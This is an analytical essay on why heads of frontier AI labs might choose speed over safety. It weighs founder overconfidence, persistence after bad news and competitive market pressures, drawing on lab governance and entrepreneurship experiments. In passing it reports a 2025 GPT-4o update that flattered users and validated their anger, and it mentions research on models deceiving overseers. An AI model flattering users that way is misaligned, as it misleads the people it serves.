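# Founder Psychology in Winner-Take-Most Technology Races and AI Companies' Safety Decisions

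## Founders, winner-take-most markets and the choice between speed and safety

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, must repeatedly decide how long to test a model before releasing it. OpenAI faced this decision in spring 2024 with GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT that its leaders had scheduled to launch in May. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic misuse. They also said that invitations to the launch party went out before the tests began. The testing took one week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Windows Central reported that OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners.

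Research on entrepreneurs offers one explanation for how the heads of AI companies choose when speed and safety conflict. Founders often overrate their chances, decision makers often persist after bad news, and people take more risk against a rival than against a stranger. Economists would look first at the market, since even a level-headed manager might hurry if coming second meant losing nearly everything. The leaders themselves say that a careful company does more good at the front of the field than behind it.

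### Why some technology markets concentrate

In a winner-take-most market, the leading firm ends up with most of the customers or profit. Web search became one, unlike the restaurant business. Economists usually attribute such markets to network effects, switching costs, scale economies and data.

A product has a network effect when each user gets more out of it because other people use it too. Suppose two messaging services, A and B, are equally good, and A has 52 of every 100 users. Everybody chooses again once a year, and the odds of choosing A are the square of the ratio of A's users to B's, so a service with twice the users is chosen four times as often. In the first year the odds are (52/48)², or about 1.17 to 1, which gives A 54% of the users. A's share then grows to 58%, 65%, 78% and 93% in the following years, and after the sixth year B has less than 1% of the users, even though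 the two products are still equally good.

This result depends on the squaring. If *s* is A's share and *k* measures how strongly size attracts users, A's next share is *s*ᵏ / (*s*ᵏ + (1 − *s*)ᵏ). With *k* = 2, A's lead keeps growing. With *k* = 1, A stays at 52%, and with *k* below 1, because tastes differ or people use both services, A falls back towards half. So a network effect lets one company take the market only if it outweighs people's other reasons for choosing a service.

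Switching costs are what a customer loses by leaving, such as time, money, stored data and habits. They slow the leader's gains. If only one user in five reconsiders each year, A gains 0.4 points in the first year instead of 2. They also protect the laggard's customers, so they make an early start valuable mainly while many people are still making their first choice.

Scale economies arise when a large part of the cost stays the same however many customers there are. A hypothetical model that costs $10 billion to develop costs $100 per customer with 100 million customers and $10 with a billion. Real commitments are far larger. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The AI segment of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company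 xAI in February 2026, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

Sums like these keep small firms out, but they do not determine which large firm wins, partly because large firms rent computing power to each other. Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX, which owns another frontier lab, $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

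Data can create a feedback loop in which more use gives a company more examples of what people want and where the model fails, the company uses those examples to improve the model, and the better model attracts more use.

How far this applies to frontier AI is less clear than talk of a race suggests. A chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when others use it, and a business can often switch to another company's model without rebuilding everything around it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, after users had disliked several of its models. One would expect this where customers can leave, although Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% that quarter.

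However, AI may have its own self-reinforcing advantage. A lab whose models do part of its research gets its next model sooner, and that model speeds up the research again. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to establish this feedback loop. If the people who set a launch date believe that being first wins, they will feel pressure to launch sooner, whether or not they are right.

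### Who controls the frontier labs

All five leaders in the table founded or co-founded their lab or its parent company, but they differ greatly in founder control. Founder control is a founder's power to decide against the wishes of the board or other shareholders.

| Lab | Leader | Who has the last word on the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk, founder | Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, co-founder | Zuckerberg |
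| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, co-founder | A trust for most seats, the seven co-founders jointly for the rest |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, co-founder | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | The board and main shareholders of its parent, Alphabet |

Musk's position is the strongest. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes shortly before the company listed its shares in June 2026. His shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one. Fortune (2026) reports that holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board whatever the other shareholders want. Only a vote of that same class can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fund overseers who objected to the plan pointed out in a letter that he could therefore lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026).

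Zuckerberg also owns shares with ten votes each, which in 2025 gave him roughly three-fifths of the votes at Meta, though he owned a much smaller part of the equity. Hassabis has no comparable voting power. He runs a division of Alphabet, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not found the company either. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a little over half of its votes in 2025, so they control the company that owns the lab but do not run the lab themselves.

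A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. It appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It holds this power through special rights, and owned only 26% of the equity after the October 2025 reorganisation, slightly less than Microsoft. It remained in control in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Altman has no controlling stake, and Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reports his explanation for his lack of equity in the company. He also does not yet answer to public shareholders. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that he called this an "ill-advised moment" to list.

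The OpenAI Foundation's ability to supervise Altman may be limited in two ways. First, the board overseeing the business was largely made up of the business's own directors. When the reorganisation took effect, every Foundation director except one sat on both boards, including Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee and only observes at the company's board. The Foundation has since added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the same terms. Second, the nonprofit board has used its power once, when it removed Altman in November 2023, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). He returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, which suggests that a board with the right to dismiss a founder may still be unable to keep him out.

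Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026, divides control in a way it calls novel. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the equity. If most of them cannot agree, the special share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

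So Amodei cannot dictate a decision as Musk can. He needs the support of other founders, and the trust can fill most of the board with people he did not choose. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders have little influence in either case.

Arrangements like these are common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. This doesn't necessarily mean that founder control improves decisions, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand it.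 Share prices also don't reflect the hazard externality, which is the danger that one company's speed creates for others.

A leader's psychology can shape a company's decisions only as far as other people allow, so it matters who controls the company. An overconfident chief executive is a smaller problem if the board can overrule them than if they appoint the board.

### The forms a safety tradeoff takes

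A safety tradeoff is a decision in which more testing, delay or restriction would slow a company down, lose it money or weaken its competitive position. Fixing a fault that drives customers away involves no such tradeoff, because the fix pays for itself and even a leader who cares only about revenue would make it.

In the GPT-4o case, the choice between speed and safety was about how long to test. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that removed Altman, told Pillay in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* that AI teams had more than once had to skip steps to launch before a competitor. The length of testing is an imperfect measure, though, because a week may be plenty for a small update with well-rehearsed tests but far too little for a new kind of model. It is better to compare the time a team had with the time it had planned for or asked for.

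A company can also restrict a model by holding it back, selling it only to selected customers, blocking certain uses, or withdrawing it after release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. It began to roll the update back three days later and acknowledged that it had not caught the problem before launch. Withdrawing a model limits harm only if the harm is reversible and the company still controls the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies.

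Allocating computing power to safety research is a less visible tradeoff, because it doesn't move a launch date. A chip running an experiment on whether a model deceives its overseers can't also train the next model or serve a paying customer. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, one percent of the rented capacity costs $12.5 million a month. A leader can leave safety work short of computing power without ever deciding against it, by repeatedly giving priority to urgent products.

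Companies also publish rules for themselves, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out which model abilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. Typically a company lists the abilities it fears, such as real help in making a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack, and describes a threshold for each. It then tests new models for signs that they are near a threshold. If one is, the company must put stated protections in place before proceeding, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on what users can obtain. If it cannot, it is supposed to hold back the release or stop developing the model. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published equivalents.

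Such a framework lets a company make part of the decision earlier and more calmly, before anyone knows which launch it will delay. Its weakness is that the company can rewrite its own rules and usually also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Pillay surveyed the field in April 2025, no law backed these policies. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the developers still write the thresholds.

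The last form concerns staff who can object. A safety team may have a veto, a right to take its worries to the board, or only an invitation to comment. Each gives the company a chance to hear bad news in time, but can also make it miss a launch date. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety practice across the whole business, so on paper staff can take objections above the chief executive. Even so, the people who described the GPT-4o tests to the Washington Post asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

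### Five explanations

When a leader chooses speed in one of these tradeoffs, there are five explanations to compare.

- Overconfidence: the leader rates the company's chances, or its ability to handle the danger, higher than the facts support.
- Escalation of commitment: having already put money, years and reputation into a course of action, the leader puts in more after evidence that it is failing.
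- Rivalry: the leader takes risks to beat a particular opponent that he or she would not take against an unknown competitor.
- Rational response to the market: the rewards for being early are so large, and so much of the danger falls on others, that any competent manager in the same seat would hurry.
- The leaders' own reasons: they hold that slowing down alone would hand the technology to someone less careful, as Amodei does when he warns that if his side builds too slowly "the authoritarian countries could win".

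These explanations can all be true, but they imply different things. If the market is the cause, replacing a founder with a hired executive should change little. If the cause is overconfidence, escalation or rivalry, decisions should vary with who leads the company and how freely that person can act. A leader who sincerely believes that slowing down alone is dangerous should become willing to slow down once rivals credibly agree to do the same.

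## The case that founders overrate their chances

In a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs that Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published in 1988, 81% put their chances of success at 70% or better, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% gave other businesses like theirs odds that good. Hogarth and Karelaia's *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* cites these figures but disputes the usual reading of them.

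Whether 70% was too high depends on what counts as failure. By one estimate that Hogarth and Karelaia cite, three-quarters of new businesses do not last more than five years. By another, half close within four years, but a third of the owners who close consider the business a success, so only 33% fail. By that measure, a founder who says 70% is about right, and only those who felt certain are clearly wrong. The gap between 81% and 39% is harder to justify. One founder may have good reason to expect to beat similar businesses, but the surveyed founders as a group could not, unless the survey happened to reach the better ones.

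### Three ways to be overconfident

Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008) distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Suppose a founder is planning a new product. She shows overestimation if she expects to finish in three months but needs six. She shows overplacement, rating herself too high relative to others, if she believes her team is faster than nine in ten competitors when it is average. She shows overprecision if she is 90% sure of finishing in March or April, but forecasts she makes with that much confidence come true only half the time.

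The three forms of overconfidence do not always occur together. Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz of ten questions each. People underestimated their scores on the easy quiz, guessing 6.1 on average when they had scored 7.3, and overestimated them on the hard quiz, guessing 4.1 when they had scored 1.9. Yet they rated themselves about average on the easy quiz and below average on the hard one.

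People who are unsure of a score guess towards the middle, and they know less about strangers' scores than about their own. After an easy quiz, they underestimate their own score and underestimate everyone else's even more, so they think they did better than others. After a hard quiz, they overestimate their own score and overestimate everyone else's even more, so they think they did worse.

A founder can be overconfident about some things and realistic about others. Hogarth and Karelaia cite work by Brian Wu and Anne Marie Knott (2006) suggesting that entrepreneurs may judge market demand soundly while overrating their own ability to run the venture. The head of an AI lab could likewise take the dangers of AI seriously and still overrate the lab's ability to control them.

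### A game in which skill drew too many people in

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999) set up a small laboratory market to test whether overplacement makes people compete when they should stay out. Danková and Servátka (2019) describe its rules and results in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, which reports their attempt to repeat the experiment.

At the start of each round, 12 to 16 people had $10 each and were told whether the market had two, four, six or eight places. They then decided simultaneously whether to enter. People who stayed out kept their $10. The experimenters ranked the entrants and split $50 among the top-ranked ones, one for each place. In a market with four places, they gained $20, $15, $10 and $5. Every other entrant lost $10. When every place was filled, the entrants' combined earnings were $50 minus $10 for each entrant without a place, so five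 such entrants brought the total to zero.

In 12 of the rounds the experimenters drew the ranks at random. In the other 12 the ranks depended on how well people did at puzzles or a quiz on sport and current events. People knew which kind of round they were in, but they did not find out their rank until after all 24 decisions, so they could not learn from their losses.

The entrants together made an average of $16.87 a round when luck determined their ranks, but lost an average of $1.56 when skill did. These totals correspond to about three excess entrants in a luck round and about five in a skill round.

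To test whether people entered because they underestimated the competition, Camerer and Lovallo asked everyone to forecast the number of entrants. Most people's forecasts were unbiased. People saw that the average entrant would earn little and entered anyway, apparently because they expected to do better than average.

The effect was strongest among people who volunteered knowing that pay would depend on skill. Camerer and Lovallo announced this in advance for half of the sessions, which attracted people who were confident in their skill. In those sessions the gap between luck rounds and skill rounds was about $27, three times the gap in the other sessions. Camerer and Lovallo called the cause reference-group neglect, which means forgetting that the others who chose to compete also think they are good. A sports fan may know more about sport than most people, but that gives them little advantage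 over other sports fans.

| Average profit of all entrants together, per round | Ranks set by luck | Ranks set by skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary volunteers | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, volunteers told that skill would matter | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| Danková and Servátka, ordinary volunteers | $25.21 | $23.75 |
| Danková and Servátka, volunteers told that skill would matter | $33.33 | $28.54 |

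Camerer and Lovallo had used only men in six of their eight sessions, so Danková and Servátka ran the game in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. The overall gap between luck and skill shrank from $18 to $3, which could easily be chance. Volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered less often than the others. Women accounted for this drop. Those who had signed up for a trivia contest often stayed out of the market, a sensible choice because they scored lower on the quiz than the men. In a second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, neither skill-based ranks nor self-selection changed how often people entered.

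In the New Zealand sessions, the switch from luck to skill did not draw in men noticeably more than women, so it would be too simple to conclude that men are overconfident and women are not. Participants there were also more cautious in general, with fewer entering even in the luck rounds. Reference-group neglect is a plausible mechanism, but two experiments of similar size gave conflicting results, so the 1999 figures alone are not a reliable measure of its strength.

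### Easy markets and hard markets

How hard the task looks also affects how many people enter. Moore, John Oesch and Charlene Zietsma (2007) found that entrepreneurs thought a lot about their own strengths and little about their competitors. But Collins writes in *Overconfidence* that, in their experiment, too many people entered only when the industry looked easy, and too few entered when it looked hard.

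Cain and colleagues found the same preference for easy contests when they let 160 people choose whether to compete on an easy quiz or a hard one, with a prize of $45 for one and $90 for the other. Two-thirds chose the easy quiz. Their average expected winnings were $2.52, against $5.09 for those who chose the hard quiz, and 74 of the 107 people in the easy contest would have done better in the hard one. They had predicted that the easy contest would be more crowded. Doubling the prize barely changed their choices, which suggests that large rewards alone are not enough to explain a crowded market, though a founder may weigh billions more carefully than a student weighs $45.

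Real industries show a similar pattern. Cain and colleagues asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries, then compared the answers with the rate at which new firms had entered 118 of those industries. Entry rates were higher in the industries people felt they understood better, even after adjusting for how hard people thought it was to get started.

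Frontier AI looks like a hard market to most people, partly because competing in it costs billions, so we would expect too few entrants, and those who do enter to be unusual. In a second experiment, Cain and colleagues let people choose a contest on a hard quiz, a contest on an easy quiz, or a small chance of $15 instead. Only 21% chose the hard quiz. These people rated themselves above average on it, while everyone else rated themselves below average. They did score higher, getting 2.3 out of ten, against 1.9 for those who chose the easy quiz and 1.2 for those who stayed out. But they thought they had scored 5.3, a bigger overestimate than either of the other groups made. The founder of a frontier lab may likewise be better at the work than nearly anyone else and still be far too hopeful about the result.

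Some of the work may also seem easy to the people doing it. A researcher who has already trained large models at another lab knows the steps and can measure progress from week to week. Safety could seem either easy or hard. A lab head who has released several models without a disaster may come to think the lab is good at safety. Rivals with the same record could think the same of their own labs, but the lab head knows the lab's own safety work in detail and the rivals' work mostly from what they publish. On the easy quiz, people overplaced themselves because they scored high and had poor information about others. If safety instead feels hard, lab heads should be less sure that they are better at it than others, but more likely to overestimate how well they have done it.

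### Could honest mistakes produce the same pattern?

The strongest argument against all this assumes nothing about psychology except that people make errors. Suppose that 1,000 people consider starting the same kind of company, and each has a 30% chance of success. Their estimates of their own chances form a bell curve around 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so as many guess too low as too high. Only those who put their chances at 50% or more start a company.

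That threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the truth, and about 91 people are at least that far out. On average, these 91 put their chance of success at 57%. They expect about 52 successes between them and get about 27. A researcher who surveyed them would conclude that founders are badly overconfident, but the survey would leave out the 909 people who did not start companies, whose estimates averaged 27%.

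The result holds even if everyone's estimate is five points lower, so that the curve centres on 25%. About 48 people still start companies, and on average they put their chances at 56%. The uncertainty of the estimates matters more. If the curve centres on 30% again but has a spread of 10 points instead of 15, only 23 people start companies, with an average estimate of 54%.

Hogarth and Karelaia demonstrate the general point with a model in which each person has a true level of skill and an imperfect estimate of it, and enters if the estimate implies a profit. They simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each set of conditions. In a market where only the best 16% could succeed, 84% of entrants failed when the estimates were unrelated to skill, and 8% still failed when the correlation between estimate and skill was 0.9. Every failed entrant in that market had overestimated their skill,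 although the population as a whole was unbiased. Frontier AI closely fits the conditions in which Hogarth and Karelaia expect apparent overconfidence to be greatest, after a technological change, when people have little experience from which to judge their own ability.

They also object to Camerer and Lovallo's interpretation of the game. A sensible person has little reason to enter when there are few places and luck sets the ranks. Once skill counts, people with some evidence that they are good do have a reason to enter, so extra entry in skill rounds does not prove overconfidence.

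This explains extra entry better than it explains losses. In Hogarth and Karelaia's unbiased model, people lower their estimates to allow for error, so entrants make money on average. Camerer and Lovallo's self-selected volunteers lost a combined $13 a round, even though participants generally forecast the number of competitors well. Either the volunteers overrated themselves to begin with or they failed to lower their estimates to allow for error. The 91 founders in the example make the second mistake. Estimates that are right on average across everyone are too high on average among the people who act on them, and a founder who knew this would correct for it.

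In *Entrepreneurial failure*, Artinger and Powell (2016) designed an experiment to test two explanations for excess market entry, confidence and fallible judgement, against each other. According to a summary from Warwick Business School, both played significant roles, and excess entry was greatest in the markets that most resembled entrepreneurship.

Later work supports distinguishing between kinds of overconfidence. Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022), in *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, combined 62 studies and found that overestimation, overplacement and overprecision have different effects at different stages of founding a company. Vörös (2024), in *Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation*, used a large international survey of entrepreneurs and linked overprecision to starting a venture. Vörös also found that new founders' overconfidence came from focusing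 mainly on themselves, as reference-group neglect would suggest. Overconfidence may matter differently once a company exists. In another meta-analysis, *Governance beyond borders*, Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues (2025) report that the link between executives' overconfidence and performance depends partly on the country.

Whether the cause is self-flattery or random error, the people who end up in charge tend to be those who overestimated their chances. The concern for AI safety is therefore much the same in either case, but the remedy differs. Choosing humbler founders would help if the cause is self-flattery, while better information would help if it is random error.

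### What founders do with evidence of their errors

Giving founders better information has had disappointing results when they interpret it themselves. In the largest of these trials, *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* (Yang, Gaulin and Seegert, 2022) followed nearly 1,000 firms in Utah for 13 months. The typical firm was seven years old and had two employees besides the founder. Every month the founders reported their revenue for the past four weeks and forecast it for the next four.

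Founders who received no help overestimated their monthly growth by a median of 5 percentage points, which compounds to about 80% over a year. Experience helped little, and owners of firms at least seven years old still overestimated by 4 points. Founders were also too sure of their forecasts. When Yang and colleagues asked them for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, their ranges were 21 points too narrow. Yet when these founders recalled the error in their last forecast, the median answer was zero.

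One group of founders therefore received a monthly reminder of their last forecast, the actual result and the difference, but this did not reduce their overestimation. Yang and colleagues also looked for founders who blamed outside causes for a shortfall in a month when the typical firm in their industry had beaten its forecast. Such excuses were strongly associated with overestimation in the group that received reminders, but had no significant connection with it in the group that did not. It seems that founders who could no longer forget their errors began to blame them on something else. This explanation is less certain than the finding that reminders failed, because such clear-cut excuses were rare, at about 3% of observations in the group without reminders.

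A third group also answered questions meant to make them think like scientists. They described a belief that set them apart from conventional wisdom in their industry, worked out what would have to be true for their plans to succeed, and said how they would test it. Their overprecision fell by about 15%, but their overestimation of monthly growth rose by about 2 points on average over the study. The rise was largest at the start and slowly faded. Thinking about what makes their company special seems to make founders more optimistic about its prospects, and founders who pitch to investors do this often.

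Yang and colleagues also report that founders who put more effort into testing their ideas, relative to theorising about them, reduced their overestimation by more than half. This result is less trustworthy than the others because the researchers randomly assigned the whole package, and founders then chose how much effort to put into testing.

Comparisons with other founders may even backfire. In *Biased Calibration*, Blaseg and Schwienbacher (2024) studied 971 entrepreneurs who saw how comparable projects had turned out. The entrepreneurs used the figures to set themselves further apart from the others, and their overplacement grew. Cain and colleagues tried a milder approach without success. They had half of their participants estimate other people's scores and choices before deciding, and 65% of this group chose the crowded easy quiz, compared with 64% of the rest. A research summary in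 SSES's *Overconfidence in Entrepreneurship Students* suggests that introductory courses can also make students, especially men, more overconfident.

Unlike two-person firms in Utah, frontier labs have finance departments, outside investors and staff who can argue back. Yang and colleagues note that a survey of large firms found no overestimation on average, but that the finance chiefs of major corporations gave even narrower ranges than the Utah founders. Large organisations may be better at correcting a leader's optimism than a leader's excessive certainty.

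### What this predicts for the heads of AI labs

If founders overplace themselves, more of them should start frontier labs than would if they judged the competition accurately, and each should be sure that their lab is safer than the rest. A founder who neglects the reference group compares the new lab with the industry's average, or with its most careless member, and forgets that the other founders also set out to be careful. If the heads of five labs each rank their own among the two safest, at least three are wrong. Each new lab also adds to the competitive pressure on everyone, and a founder who is wrong about being safer does so without providing a safer lab.

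Selection is likely to make judgements about hazards too favourable as well, even if no single leader is biased. Suppose five labs build similar models and each makes an independent, unbiased estimate of the danger. The lab with the lowest estimate has the least reason to wait. On average, the lowest of five such estimates is about 1.2 standard deviations below the truth, so the first lab to release will tend to be one that underestimates its model's danger. The error shrinks if the labs share their evidence, because their estimates then differ less, and grows if leaders also overrate their own labs' safeguards.

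People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks, and making a new kind of model safe is hard, so leaders are likely to allow too little time for it. Overprecision makes this worse, because a leader who is sure of the date leaves no slack for a test that goes badly. OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety tests began, which could mean that it was sure the model would pass or that it cared more about the date than the result. A longer record of planned and actual times for safety work would help distinguish overconfidence from ordinary uncertainty, because an overconfident lab would nearly always need more time than planned, while a lab that was merely uncertain would sometimes need less.

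## The case that founders persist after bad news

A founder who starts out too optimistic can still do well by changing course when bad results come in. Research on escalation of commitment suggests that people are often slow to abandon a failing plan they chose themselves.

### The experiment behind the idea

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 undergraduates to act as the finance chief of a company whose earnings had been falling for years. Half of them first chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should receive $10 million for development. They then saw five years of results. Some learned that their division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and the rest learned the opposite. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. The other half of the students made only this last decision,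 after reading that a different financial officer had made the first one.

Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million students gave to the division that had received the first $10 million. Students who had chosen the division themselves and then seen it do badly gave it $13.1 million on average, nearly two-thirds of the money. The other three groups averaged between $8.4 million and $9.4 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, since cutting the division's funds would mean admitting a mistake, while investing more kept open the chance of being proved right.

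Later replications have mostly failed to find the central feature of this result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) ran the task online with 400 Americans. People again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, but they gave less after bad results, whoever had made the choice.

| Average sum given to the division chosen first, out of $20 million | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
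| --- | --- | --- |
| Own choice, bad results | $13.1 million | $8.4 million |
| Own choice, good results | $9.2 million | $11.5 million |
| Someone else's choice, bad results | $9.4 million | $7.0 million |
| Someone else's choice, good results | $8.4 million | $9.0 million |

In the newer data, choosing the division oneself added $2.5 million after good results and $1.4 million after bad ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that failure strengthens people's attachment to their choices. A simpler explanation is that people who chose a division already liked it.

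Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), found even less. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. They had left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing, which might matter if self-justification causes escalation. But Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, had also found no escalation among people responsible for a choice that turned out badly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) is more favourable to Staw. Among its 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, though neither was necessary.

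There is fair evidence that people favour their own past choices, but much weaker evidence that bad news makes them invest more. This suggests that leaders of AI labs are more likely to underreact to a warning than to speed up because of it.

### Why people might persist

Self-justification is only one possible cause. People may also spend more because of money they have already spent and cannot recover, which economists call a sunk cost. Pooled experiments show a sunk-cost effect, but its size varies greatly with the kind of decision. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same people treated sunk costs as a reason to spend more in hypothetical stories but did the reverse in actual decisions.

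Some of the apparent effect may come from how close a project is to completion. A project that is nine-tenths finished needs only the last tenth of its budget, so finishing it can be sensible even if starting it was not. In some experiments the people who had spent the most were also the closest to finishing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of past spending from the effect of being nearly done.

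Fear of losing face is a social cause of persistence. Leaders who have promised investors and staff that a plan will work harm their own reputations by dropping it, even if they privately know that it has failed. Recent tests have given little support to another explanation psychologists have proposed, that people persist to avoid regretting that they gave up too soon. Dhanda and colleagues asked 568 people to imagine a $10 bet on whether a bus would come soon. People were no more willing to continue the bet when they had made it themselves or when they knew they would learn the outcome.

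*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) compares these theories in a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* concludes from it that escalation is several different behaviours. Some protect a person's image, some arise because managers and owners want different things, and some result from a lack of information or alternatives. Greater self-awareness would not stop all of these.

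The cause of persistence matters when a company changes its leader. A successor has no need to justify a predecessor's choice, but inherits the money spent and the nearly finished work. Successors may even feel bound by other people's efforts. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time and money into it.

### What a stake in the company does

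Arnold Cooper, who worked on the survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, later studied reinvestment with Anne McCarthy and David Schoorman. They followed 1,112 firms and reported in 1993 that owners were more likely to expand their firm if they had founded it rather than bought it, and also if they were more overconfident. These findings cover expansion in general, including by healthy firms, so they don't show that founders persist after bad news. Founders might simply have more appetite for growth than buyers, which would produce a gap in good years too. The theory predicts that the gap widens when results disappoint.

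Studies of people's attitudes have a similar weakness. *Cleaning up the big muddy* (Silla, 2020) surveyed 229 entrepreneurs, most of them recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Those who felt more strongly that the company was theirs were also more committed to it, even after Silla adjusted for the company's performance. But Silla measured commitment by asking whether they cared about the company's fate and would work hard for it, which is close to asking whether they felt it was theirs. *Escalation of commitment in entrepreneurship-minded groups* (Markovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2014) observed decisions instead. In that study, 447 graduate business students ran simulated companies in groups of three, and the groups keenest on becoming entrepreneurs escalated their commitment more.

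The clearest evidence comes from *Equity stakes and exit* (Elfenbein, Knott and Croson, 2017). The experimenters gave each participant a simulated company without revealing whether it was high-profit or low-profit. Participants watched the company's noisy results and estimated the chance that it was high-profit, and the experimenters paid all of them for accuracy. The "entrepreneurs" also received the company's profits and decided when to close it, while the "advisors" could only recommend a closing date.

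On average, advisors to a low-profit company recommended closing it at nearly the best time, while entrepreneurs closed theirs too late. The entrepreneurs responded about as much as the advisors to good results but less to bad ones, and they wanted to be surer of failure before they closed. Their decisions were nearly right given what they believed, but their stake in the company had distorted those beliefs.

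Participants in this experiment had no sunk costs to recover and could not improve the company by working harder or choosing better, which rules out several of the usual explanations, including overconfidence in one's own ability. Participants who were too sure of their knowledge, or who believed that they controlled what happened to them, were more likely never to close a bad company. Similarly, Singer and Singer had noticed that people who believed in their own control did not react to bad results, while people who credited outside forces cut the failing division's funds. Founders of frontier labs probably lean strongly towards believing in their own control, since few people who doubt their influence over events would start one.

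Elfenbein and colleagues gave the entrepreneurs profits and control together, so their experiment can't show which of the two distorted their beliefs. Among AI leaders, Musk has both at SpaceX, while Altman runs OpenAI without owning equity in it. If profits rather than control distort beliefs, Altman should, other things being equal, respond better to bad news about OpenAI than Musk does to bad news about SpaceX. If control is enough to distort beliefs, owning no equity gives little protection.

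### When carrying on is right

Persisting after a failure is sometimes reasonable. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues (2007) that past investment often provides information, for example about how much more work a project needs. A calculation can show how many more attempts a failed project deserves.

Suppose that each attempt costs $100 million, success is worth $1 billion, and the approach has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each attempt has a 40% chance of working; otherwise none will. The first attempt therefore has a 20% chance of success and is worth $200 million on average. If it fails, the chance that the approach is sound drops to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. The second attempt then has a 15% chance of success and is worth $150 million. After two failures, a third attempt is worth about $106 million, which is still more than it costs, so the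 company should continue even if it ignores the money already spent. After three failures, a fourth is worth only about $71 million, and the company should stop.

A biased founder would persist longer. A founder who began 80% sure that the approach was sound, and then learned correctly from each failure, would stop only after the fifth. So would a founder who began with the right odds but gave each failure half its proper weight. An outsider who saw five attempts could not tell which of these biases the founder had, or whether the founder instead had good private reasons for confidence.

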